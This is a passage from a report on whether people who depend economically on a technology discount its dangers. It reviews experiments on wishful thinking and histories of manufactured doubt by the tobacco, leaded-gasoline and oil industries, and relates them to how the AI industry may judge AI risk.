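An engineer puts the chance that a new AI model is dangerous at 1%, and a worried outsider puts it at 80%. A testing firm unfamiliar to both then declares the model dangerous. Both think the firm is equally likely to be competent or useless. A competent firm would be right 90% of the time, while a useless one would call a model dangerous half the time, whether or not it was. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the engineer should move to 2.3% and the outsider to 90%.

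The engineer should also think less of the firm. Her estimate of the chance that it is competent falls from 50% to 18%, because competent testers would rarely raise an alarm about a model that is almost certainly safe. If the firm had called the model safe, her estimate would have risen to 64%. She has followed the rule exactly and would do the same if she had no stake in the model, even though she seems to be rejecting bad news because she dislikes it.

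This undermines one of the two tests for telling an honest low estimate from a motivated one, which was whether a person checks good and bad news with equal care. An honest optimist has good reason to check bad news more carefully, because it is more surprising. Kahan's work on numeracy and politics is open to this objection, because he did not assign his participants' politics. So is research in which people seemed to give too little weight to bad news about their own futures. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, note that critics have explained those results as ordinary belief updating.

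The other test, changing the stake while keeping the evidence the same, is still valid. If a coin toss decides who has a stake, the two groups start with the same beliefs on average, so a lasting difference in their beliefs must come from the stake or from something that comes with it.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which two people read the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident. The experimenters randomly assigned one to be the plaintiff, who wanted a large award, and the other to be the defendant, who wanted a small one. Each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two then tried to agree on a settlement, and both lost money if they failed.

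Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. When people learned their role before reading the case file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively, which fits Kunda's account and Tetlock's finding about timing. They also found that teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania judged fairness in a biased way during real negotiations.

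Mayraz (2011) pointed out a more mundane explanation in *Wishful Thinking*. People preparing to argue a case look for arguments on their own side, remember those best and base their prediction on them, regardless of how they want the judge to rule. Marketers and product managers at an AI company do much the same in their jobs, so the work itself might lead them to discount AI's dangers even if they owned no shares.

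Neither explanation gives much support to the scrutiny view that people with opposing interests will expose each other's errors. More than a quarter of the pairs who knew their roles from the start ended in deadlock, even though both sides had the same file and a financial incentive to agree. Babcock and Loewenstein reduced the deadlocks by making bargainers think about the weaknesses in their own case, which their opponents had evidently not got them to do.

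### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz then designed an experiment in which the participants had no position to argue for. He showed 145 Oxford students, none of them in economics, finance or business, a series of charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. In half the sessions, the participants were "farmers", who earned more the higher the later price was (in most sessions, £1 for every £1,000 above £4,000). In the other half, they were "bakers", who earned more the lower it was. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accurate predictions.

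On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did. The gap was larger for charts the students found hard to predict, and it did not shrink when Mayraz raised the maximum bonus from £1 to £5. Confident students were more biased than hesitant ones, so the gap didn't come from people who thought the task was hopeless and named a price they liked. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted shading their predictions, but with them included the gap was still £390.

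Other researchers have had trouble finding the same thing. Engelmann and colleagues list several attempts:

- Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) failed to replicate Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead.
- Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in one task out of three.
- Barron (2021) found no sign of it in how people revised their chances of winning money.
- Krizan and Windschitl (2007) pooled the psychological studies and found that desire affected people's outright predictions but not the probabilities they stated.

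The last result is awkward for the discounting view, since estimates of catastrophic risk are usually stated as probabilities.

### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had failed because they offered prizes, while the theory is mostly about dread. In their own experiments, participants earned money for correctly identifying a pattern, such as stripes tilted left or right. One of the two patterns signaled a threat, usually a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within eight seconds. The researchers kept switching which pattern was the threatening one, and participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock or loss followed. Participants who wanted to feel calmer could do so only by misreading the pattern.

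| Participants | What the bad pattern could bring | Accuracy on bad patterns, compared with good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Electric shock | 4 points lower |
| 221 | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 17 points lower |
| 426 | Loss of £1 | 4 points lower |
| 407 | Loss of £1 | 8 points lower |
| 300 | Loss of £0.50 | 14 points lower |
| 300 | No gain of £0.50 | 5 points higher |

In the last two rows, people could end up with the same amounts of money, but one group thought of the bad outcome as a loss and the other as a missed gain. The loss group misread the bad patterns more often, while the missed-gain group did the reverse. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some of the second group were hedging, since anyone who correctly answers "no gain" at least collects the accuracy bonus.

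Based on these results, shareholders who think of the AI boom as money they already have would be more likely to discount a threat to it than those who think of it as money they might make. Economic dependence on AI should therefore have the most effect after people have come to count on the income.

Ambiguity increased the errors in each of the first four experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, the gap was about 2 points for easy patterns and 8 points for the hardest. People who misread threatening patterns in one half of an experiment also tended to misread them in the other half.

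### When paying for accuracy helped

In the experiment with losses of £0.10 or £5, the gap stayed at about 17 points when the bonus for a correct answer was raised from £0.10 to £8. With the larger bonus, participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they had seen each pattern for only a fraction of a second and had nothing more to examine.

In the experiment with 407 people, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and they could count the dots if they wanted to. About half never did. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear bias. The higher bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted but had no effect on those who never did.

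Money helped when it led people to collect better evidence, but it didn't make them more honest with themselves about evidence they already had. This is a problem for the earlier example of the head of an AI release, who keeps an accurate belief because a false one would cost her $9,000. Engelmann and colleagues started with a model in which people make that kind of trade-off, but replaced it because of their results. In the new model, self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence, and is impossible beyond it.

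For AI, the scrutiny view looks strongest on questions that people can settle by looking harder, such as how often a model breaks a rule in testing. No one can directly measure the chance that a more capable model will one day escape human control. A company could spend a great deal on that question and still have evidence ambiguous enough to support the answer it prefers.

The discounting view also holds that deeper dependence brings more discounting. These experiments give decent evidence that having something to lose can bias a belief, but very little that having more to lose biases it further. Raising the possible loss fifty-fold, from £0.10 to £5, made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. When Mayraz halved the stakes, the gap between farmers and bakers roughly halved too, but he had too few students to be sure.

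### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in finance, so evidence from higher stakes is less conclusive. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, asked whether managers like those in Bénabou's example, who packaged mortgages into securities, had seen the crash coming. They took 400 mid-level managers from the 2006 attendance list of the industry's main conference and used public records to trace every home the managers had bought or sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law.

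House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006 and had fallen by more than 30% by the end of 2011. A manager who expected this could have sold before the crash, or at least not bought a second home in 2005. On average, the managers didn't sell early, and they bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses during the boom. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. Managers whose firms' shares performed badly in the crisis did particularly badly.

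The study uses managers' own home purchases to separate sincere error from concealment. A manager who lied to clients about housing, or who expected a crash but stayed for the bonuses, had no reason to take the same risk when buying a home. The purchases fit an honest mistake or motivated discounting better than they fit concealment.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' full finances, so some may have hedged elsewhere, though betting against house prices was difficult. The managers' homes are also weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans, the risky mortgages at the center of the crisis. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A firm can apparently conceal what it knows about a bad product while sincerely misjudging the wider danger, and investigators who find the concealment may overlook the misjudgment.

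The evidence doesn't settle whether the managers' sincere error was motivated. In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but worked outside securitization, did better with their own homes than the managers did. This suggests that people with relevant knowledge could do better. But the managers may have chosen to work in mortgages because they were already optimistic about housing. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge in the published study that a careful, unbiased reader of the evidence might have missed the bubble.

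Repeating this test on AI executives would be hard. A second home loses value in a housing crash, so buying one is evidence that the buyer didn't expect a crash. Hardly any purchase pays off if everyone dies, so an executive who privately expected extinction might invest much like anyone else.

### Depending on something one doesn't understand

The stakes so far have been financial, but people can also depend on somebody else to deal with a problem. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, studied how this kind of dependence affects people's willingness to learn about the problem. They proposed that people who find an issue too complex feel dependent on the government to handle it, so they come to trust the government more and then avoid information that might damage that trust.

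In the simplest of the five studies, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental energy sources in either plain language or jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted the government more to manage the energy sources, rating their trust at 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the plain-language group. A second study, with 46 students, found that feelings of dependence accounted for part of the effect. In a third, 163 Americans read that the country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. Those who thought energy policy was too complex for them to understand were more inclined than the others to avoid the subject, but only if they had read the 40-year figure.

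The fourth study is the most useful here because it supports both views. In early 2011, after the recession, Shepherd and Kay gave 197 Americans either a simple or a complex description of the economy and asked which news articles they wanted to read. Among people who read the simple description, those hurt most by the recession were the most interested in bad news about the economy, as the scrutiny view predicts. Among people who read the complex one, that extra interest disappeared, though they still wanted the good news. Having a financial stake made people more interested in bad news when they thought they could understand it.

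A final study of 58 Canadians tested the whole chain and found evidence for each link. But the samples are small, and several of the main results in the first three studies only just reached statistical significance. The first link also need not reflect motivated thinking, since it is sensible to leave a difficult subject to people who know more about it. And Shepherd and Kay varied how complex an issue seemed, not how much anyone depended on the government, so their evidence that complexity produces dependence is stronger than their evidence that dependence produces avoidance.

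Kay later worked with Troy Campbell on solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they gave people a scientific forecast of how much the climate would warm and a policy for dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. But in another experiment, on violent break-ins, supporters of gun control played down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

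Solution aversion could lead people who depend on AI to discount its risks even if they don't dread a catastrophe. If the only remedy they hear about is a halt to AI development, they have a motive to doubt the danger, and a cheaper remedy might make them more willing to accept that the danger is real. The updating critique applies here too, though. A Republican who distrusts advocates of regulation could reasonably treat a forecast paired with a call for regulation as weaker evidence, just as the engineer did with the testing firm. Campbell and Kay randomly assigned the remedy but not the participants' politics, so their results can't fully separate dislike of the remedy from distrust of the people who propose it.

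### From eight seconds to an economy

The biases in the randomized experiments are modest. Farmers and bakers differed by £452 in a range of £12,000, and threats lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average in the first four pattern experiments. Believing that a 5% risk is 0.1% would be a much larger error. None of these experiments tested a rare event. The patterns came up about equally often, and nobody knows whether wishful thinking can lower people's estimates of a small probability as easily as it can sway their judgment between two about equally likely outcomes.

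The experiments are also short. Engelmann and colleagues found hints that people get used to shocks and misread fewer patterns over time, but the bias grew in one of the experiments with money. Over a career, the bias could shrink or grow.

The mortgage managers are the best reason to doubt that higher stakes and longer experience curb wishful thinking, since they had large sums of their own money at risk for years. However, Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, offer some reason for hope. They found that professional stock analysts react too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings and too much when forecasting its capital expenditure, and they explain both with a model in which analysts engage in more wishful thinking when it costs them less. If that is right, cost does restrain professionals, even though it didn't restrain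 people looking at stripes. But nobody varied the analysts' costs in an experiment, so the support for the model comes from its fit with the pattern of their forecasts.

The largest gap between the pattern experiments and a real economy is that the experiments tested individuals, not institutions. Participants couldn't ask a colleague, hire an expert or see how others had answered. People in an economy can, and the advice they get may reduce a bias or strengthen it, depending on who pays for the advice and how people who report bad news are treated. A bias of 8 points in one person could vanish in a company that rewards employees for finding faults, or become policy in one that promotes optimists.

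## How the tobacco, lead and oil industries kept dangers in doubt

The cigarette, leaded gasoline and oil industries are the standard examples of manufactured doubt, an organized effort to make a well-supported danger look scientifically unsettled. *The science of spin* adds others, including asbestos companies, opioid makers and the National Football League, which obscured the link between football and brain disease.

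These histories, which people often cite in support of the discounting view, fit it imperfectly. People who manufacture doubt know how strong the evidence is, so they are lying rather than engaging in motivated discounting. In each case, then, it matters who knew about the danger and who was sincerely mistaken.

### The cigarette makers and their research committee

By late 1953 at least five published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, including work by the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill. That December the American researcher Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that 58% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancerous tumors. *Time* and *Reader's Digest* covered the research, and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices fell.

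In the same month the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had avoided such meetings since 1939 because of a price-fixing conviction. The historian Allan Brandt described what followed when he testified in the government's racketeering case against the companies (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*). He was testifying for one side, but much of his account comes from the files of John Hill, whose public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, the companies hired.

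Hill & Knowlton's staff saw smokers' fear as the problem to solve. In an early assessment, they wrote that millions of Americans would feel a "guilty fear" every time they lit a cigarette, and that logic would not cure it. This fear is close to what economists now call anticipatory utility, and the firm was in effect offering to relieve smokers of it. In a memo of 24 December, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm lamented that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

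The executives had in mind a committee that would put out reassuring information. Hill thought the public would see the companies as self-interested if they merely called the danger unproven, so he advised them to pay for research, and they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. His firm also warned that no company should suggest its own brand was less risky than the others. Until then, brands had competed on health, and Philip Morris had hired researchers to test whether its smoke was less irritating than its rivals'. The scrutiny view relies on rivals having a reason to expose each other's dangers, but the tobacco companies agreed not to do so.

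The Tobacco Industry Research Committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. The companies wrote that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business, that they believed their products were not injurious, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. Associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners signed it alongside the manufacturers.

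Scientists at R. J. Reynolds, a major cigarette manufacturer, gathered evidence linking smoking to cancer in the 1950s. In February 1953 Claude Teague reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several suspect chemicals from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, including the potent carcinogen benzpyrene, and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. By 1959 Rodgman's laboratory had identified more than thirty chemicals of this type in smoke, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice.

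Teague had not called the link proven, and a scientist who thinks a danger is 95% likely can truthfully say that nobody has proved it. The companies discussed whether anyone had proved the danger and avoided the question of how likely it was.

They also controlled the committee's research. Its first chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had just retired as president of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The day after the Plaza meeting, he had listed "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop" among the industry's roughest hurdles. The executive director came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific background, and a group of industry lawyers oversaw the work. According to Brandt, the committee mostly funded basic research on how cancers form, which did little to establish how cigarettes affect smokers.

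The lawyers' role grew. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that they made many of the funding decisions themselves from 1966, and that between 1972 and 1991 the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects". In 1978 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that some of these were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. The method was in use before tobacco companies adopted it. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that sugar producers set up their own research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

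It is harder to say who was persuaded. American cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose until 1963, but addiction and the new filter cigarettes would explain some of the rise. Some scientists also had doubts that did not come from the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*, Brandt conceded under cross-examination that some prominent researchers were still reluctant to name smoking as a definite cause after 1959. He had written that the medical profession reached a consensus in the 1950s. Both can be true, since a consensus can exist despite a few respectable dissenters, and the industry sought out those dissenters.

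### Who wrote the reviews of passive smoking

Secondhand smoke is less dangerous than smoking, so its danger is easier to dispute. Doll and Hill found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk by 16%. Errors in the data could produce an effect of that size, for example if some of the "non-smokers" used to smoke, and honest researchers had to rule this out.

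Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) asked why experts who reviewed this research reached opposite conclusions. They collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, rated the quality of each and recorded whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. The news report BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* gives enough of the counts to rebuild the main result:

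| Authors of the review | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Concluded that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 |
| No known tie | 10 | 65 |

Of the reviews by authors with industry ties, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the others. Bero describes the gap as "about 90 times", which is an odds ratio; the percentages differ by a factor of seven. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest. After adjustment for other features of the reviews, the odds were 88 times as high for authors with ties. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 477, because only two of the reviews by authors with ties found harm.

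Barnes and Bero found that no other feature they tested predicted a review's conclusion, including its quality and whether it was peer-reviewed. A careful reader of a single review therefore had little chance of spotting the pattern, and three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose their funding.

The study can't show that money changed any reviewer's mind, since companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger. Either way, the public can end up with published research that leans toward the industry, even if every author writes sincerely.

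Some of the industry's research was dishonest. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study of lung cancer among people exposed to others' smoke. Tobacco companies responded with a study meant to show that Hirayama had misclassified smokers as non-smokers. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the project, and the published paper named only an industry consultant as its author. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators on the project, had kept the original data. He later reported that the paper left out data that didn't support the industry's argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

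In the 1990s Philip Morris also lobbied European officials to adopt standards of evidence under which they would disregard any study that found less than a doubling of risk. The evidence on smoking itself would easily have met that standard, but a 16% increase in risk never could, no matter how many studies found it or how many people breathed the smoke. According to a panel by Smith, Gilmore and Fooks in the same chapter, the European Union had not adopted such a standard by late 2000.

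One episode partly supports the scrutiny view. In 1992, when the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to classify passive smoke as a cause of cancer, the tobacco industry submitted a mass of criticism. Bero, a critic of the tobacco companies, writes that some of it was valid and improved the report. She adds that the volume of comments probably delayed publication, and the industry later challenged the report in court on procedural grounds. The companies had a lot to lose and did look hard for mistakes, but only for ones that overstated the danger.

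### Leaded gasoline and Kehoe's rule

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid added to gasoline to stop car engines from knocking. In October 1924, less than two years after it went on sale, workers making it at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had discovered the additive's use in engines, had taken time off the year before to recover from lead poisoning. He nevertheless washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to persuade them it was safe.

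Everyone accepted that concentrated tetraethyl lead was deadly, but they disputed whether the exhaust of cars that burned it in tiny amounts was dangerous. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts how the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in April 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". In 1980 David Collingridge described the same dilemma, that a technology's harms often become clear only once it is too widely used to change easily.

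The Surgeon General held a one-day conference on 20 May 1925, while sales of leaded gasoline were suspended. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, describes the conference and takes its title from a remark made there by Frank Howard, who represented the manufacturers. Critics wanted the companies to show that leaded exhaust was safe before selling any more. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the industry, replied that nobody should throw away so useful a product on the basis of opinions. He promised that sales would stop at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public.

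Kehoe's rule was that harm must be shown before anyone acts. In March 1954, George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, similarly promised tobacco distributors that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought or knowledge that its product was harmful.

Kehoe's rule has some merit, since leaded fuel allowed more efficient engines, evidence about exhaust was thin, and a society that banned every suspected hazard would give up many harmless things. But it takes no account of how bad the harm would be. The knowing gamblers described earlier compare the benefit *B* with *p* × *L*, the chance of harm times its size. If *B* is 1, *L* is 10 and *p* is 20%, the expected harm is 2, twice the benefit, and they would stop. Under Kehoe's rule sales would continue, even if *L* were a thousand, because a 20% chance isn't proof. When the first proof of a danger is the catastrophe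 itself, following the rule means acting too late.

Whether evidence of harm is found also depends on how thoroughly people look for it. After the conference, the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers over several months. Of these, 134 were drivers and garage workers exposed to leaded gasoline. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. But if leaded gasoline had made one in a thousand such workers seriously ill during the study, there would still have been an 87% chance of finding no cases among 134 people. The committee itself warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it urged the government to keep investigating.

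The government left most of that work to the industry. General Motors had already paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under terms that let the company's subsidiary approve papers before publication. Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He also ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which was founded with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. For about forty years his laboratory produced much of the world's research on lead and health. The people best placed to find the proof required by the rule therefore worked for the companies that would lose from it.

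Kehoe's findings seemed to support him. He found lead in workers who handled the additive, in other workers at the same plant, and in Mexican farmers who lived far from any traffic. He concluded that lead is a natural part of the human body and that people excrete about as much as they take in. He also concluded that no one is poisoned until the lead in their blood passes a threshold of about 80 micrograms per 100 milliliters, which was well above the level in most Americans.

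But his comparison groups had been exposed to lead too. The other workers breathed the air of the same plant, and the farmers ate from pottery with a lead glaze. If everyone in a study has absorbed the pollutant, the comparison group looks much like the exposed group, and researchers can mistake contamination for a natural level.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had measured the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites. The work required a cleaner laboratory than anyone had built before, and it taught him how much stray lead there was in everything else. He and a colleague had also found far more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, a sign that much of it had arrived recently. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. He estimated that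 Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He thought Patterson was woefully ignorant of medicine, but recommended publishing it so that everyone would see its faults. Later measurements supported Patterson. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that at its peak, leaded gasoline raised lead in airborne particles to between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

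Kehoe's view had spread well beyond the companies that paid him. In 1972, when the EPA first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support it, because, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, it went against conventional wisdom. Few of those scientists are likely to have had any stake in leaded gasoline, but most had probably learned about lead from industry-funded research.

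### What Exxon projected and what it told people

Exxon's scientists could read about the danger in research published by climate scientists at universities. In 1977 one of them, Exxon's James Black, told senior managers that humanity was most likely to change the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Exxon then began its own climate research, and in the 1980s its scientists published papers with academics.

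In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every known temperature forecast that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, in line with independent forecasts of the time. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the company's forecasts scored 72% on average, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

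ExxonMobil presented climate change to the public as more doubtful than its own research indicated. Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared the company's research papers and internal documents with its paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. About 80% of the papers and internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people. Only 12% of the opinion pieces did, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected, with some justification, that many of the pieces came from Mobil, which was separate from Exxon until the two merged in 1999.

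Exxon gave its employees much the same message as it gave the public. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, used an AI research tool to search the company's staff magazines and found no mention of climate as a planet-wide system before 1992. The newsletter *Exxon Today* then ran a series of articles, beginning with "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare". In November 1997, shortly before the Kyoto climate conference, Exxon told readers that the link between fossil fuels and warming was "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty, not scientific knowledge". In July 1999 it said in the newsletter that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models" or sheer speculation, although its own scientists had been making and publishing such projections since the early 1980s.

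An ExxonMobil spokesman responded to the 2023 study by repeating that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. He pointed to a 2019 judgment in which a New York court cleared the company of misleading investors. That case concerned how Exxon had accounted for the future cost of climate rules, so it has little bearing on what managers understood in the 1980s. The judge also wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

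Exxon has also said over the years that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. Supran and colleagues' results support this, since Exxon's forecasts matched those of other scientists. No one in 1985 could have known which forecasts would turn out right, so an accurate forecast does not show that its makers were certain. But if Exxon knew what other scientists knew, it had no private reason to think the danger was smaller than they did, which makes its public statements harder to excuse.

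### Denial began when somebody threatened to act

Dependence alone does not explain the industries' denial, because the denial was not strongest when they depended most on their products. Cigarette companies had depended on cigarettes for decades before 1953, but they organized their campaign within weeks of the mouse study. The makers of tetraethyl lead defended it when it was new and they could have dropped it at modest cost. Exxon depended on oil throughout, but its scientists discussed warming fairly openly in the early 1980s. The articles in *Exxon Today* began in 1992, the year of the first global climate treaty, and multiplied around Kyoto.

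Exxon's denials became more emphatic even as the evidence for danger grew stronger. By then, the company faced the prospect of regulation. This resembles solution aversion, except that a company that wants to avoid the solution can as easily lie about the problem as sincerely doubt it. Regulation was also not the only change, since oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, Exxon cut its climate research, and different people were in charge by the 1990s.

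Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the size of an income is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether its owner will deny a danger. Owners have little reason to deny anything while their income is safe, however large it is, but a proposal to take away even a small income can provoke denial, particularly if the owner expects it to grow.

### How many people were lying?

In a 1969 memo quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*, someone at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The writer seemed to accept that the danger was real, but called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Together with Rodgman's reports and the Japanese study, the memo is strong evidence that some people in the tobacco industry knew the danger and hid it.

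That doesn't mean every executive did. Weissman worked for Philip Morris, while Teague and Rodgman reported to R. J. Reynolds. Without evidence of what Weissman had read by March 1954, we can't tell whether he was lying to the distributors, had convinced himself the product was safe, or trusted the wrong people.

Internal documents can reveal less than they seem to, because company staff learned to write them with outside readers in mind. Akselrad and Proctor use the word "eavescasting" for memos written with a future lawsuit in mind. They report that by the 1970s cigarette makers realized their files might become public and required staff to use guarded language. A file with no admissions is therefore weak evidence that a company was sincere. Robert Proctor testifies as an expert for people suing the cigarette companies.

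Some companies preferred not to learn about the dangers of their products. In 1986 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson advised that its parent company should stop producing information abroad that could help people suing it. An executive who follows such advice limits what there is to know, so he need not lie or deceive himself. The result looks like the information avoidance that Bénabou and Tirole describe, but the motive is legal. The four states of mind set out at the start of this report do not cover this case, because they are defined on the assumption that the decision-maker's actions don't change the evidence.

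Kehoe is the best candidate for sincere error, because he recommended publishing Patterson's paper, which a man hiding the truth would have tried to stop. His livelihood depended on lead being safe, and he demanded far stronger evidence of harm than of safety, which is typical of motivated reasoning. An honest scientist also behaves this way when an outsider contradicts thirty years of results. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution by Ross and Amter, finds many people like Kehoe behind the polluters. They were intelligent, often well-meaning scientists and engineers who thought they knew best how to manage the problem.

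The people who lied about the dangers and the people who wanted to believe them depended on each other. A tobacco farmer in 1954 had good reason to want cigarettes to be safe, but on Kunda's account he also needed a respectable case for believing it, and he had no research of his own. The committee gave him a scientific director, an advisory board and a list of other possible causes of cancer. A few people who knew better could therefore make it respectable for many others to believe what they wanted to.

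Companies worked hard to keep the dangers in doubt among their own people. Between 1975 and 1988, the tobacco industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, ran sixteen sessions of its College of Tobacco Knowledge to teach employees, wholesalers, lawyers and other allies that "smoking and health is still a question" and that statistics can't prove a cause. Exxon's newsletters reached refinery workers who had no other contact with the company's climate scientists. Neither record shows how many of these people were convinced. The college's dean told one class to keep what they had heard to themselves, so at least some of them must have suspected that outsiders would find it unconvincing.

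### The hazards that nobody writes about

Historians chose tobacco, lead and oil because each killed or threatened a great many people, and because each industry resisted for decades, which gave historians a lot to write about. An industry that changed its product within a few months of a warning leaves them very little.

This can make denial look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 industries learn that a product is dangerous, and 20 deny it for decades while 80 deal with it promptly. If historians write about 15 of the deniers and 5 of the others, a reader of all 20 histories will conclude that three in four industries deny their dangers, when the true figure is one in five. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

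Lawsuits also affect which industries can be studied. Bero points out that the public can read the tobacco companies' files because courts and legal settlements forced their release, and that most industries' files remain closed. A library of industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco, holds about 150 million pages, a large part of them from tobacco companies. Akselrad and Proctor estimate that only tens of thousands of pages of internal fossil fuel documents are public. Current lawsuits may bring out more documents, which could make Exxon look better or worse.

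The histories also leave out companies that denied a danger and were right. In the 1990s thousands of women sued Dow Corning, claiming that its silicone breast implants caused autoimmune disease. The company denied it, in terms much like the tobacco companies', and filed for bankruptcy in 1995. In 1999 a committee of the U.S. Institute of Medicine found no good evidence for the link. If companies deny true and false accusations equally often, one cannot tell from a denial whether the product is safe.

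There is some evidence that mistaken alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner, in the same European Environment Agency volume as Bero's chapter, examined 88 cases that critics had described as regulatory false alarms and judged that only four really were. But their list came from critics of regulation, so it would miss any alarm that faded before a government acted. The volume's title, *Late lessons from early warnings*, also suggests that its editors were looking for cases where the warnings had been right.

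The tobacco, lead and oil cases show that an industry can keep a danger in doubt for decades, and how it can do so, but they can't show how often this happens. These dangers were also easier to deny because they did their harm slowly and showed up mainly in statistics, so no single death or storm could be attributed to the product with certainty. A manufacturer has much less room to dispute a sudden, visible harm such as a boiler explosion.

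A fairer test would start with a list of expert warnings from a given year, compiled before anyone knew which were right, and track how each industry responded. On the discounting view, the industries with the most revenue at stake should have been the slowest to accept the warnings that proved correct, whereas on the scrutiny view they should have been among the first, because they had the most people checking.

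## What AI developers, chipmakers and corporate users say about the danger

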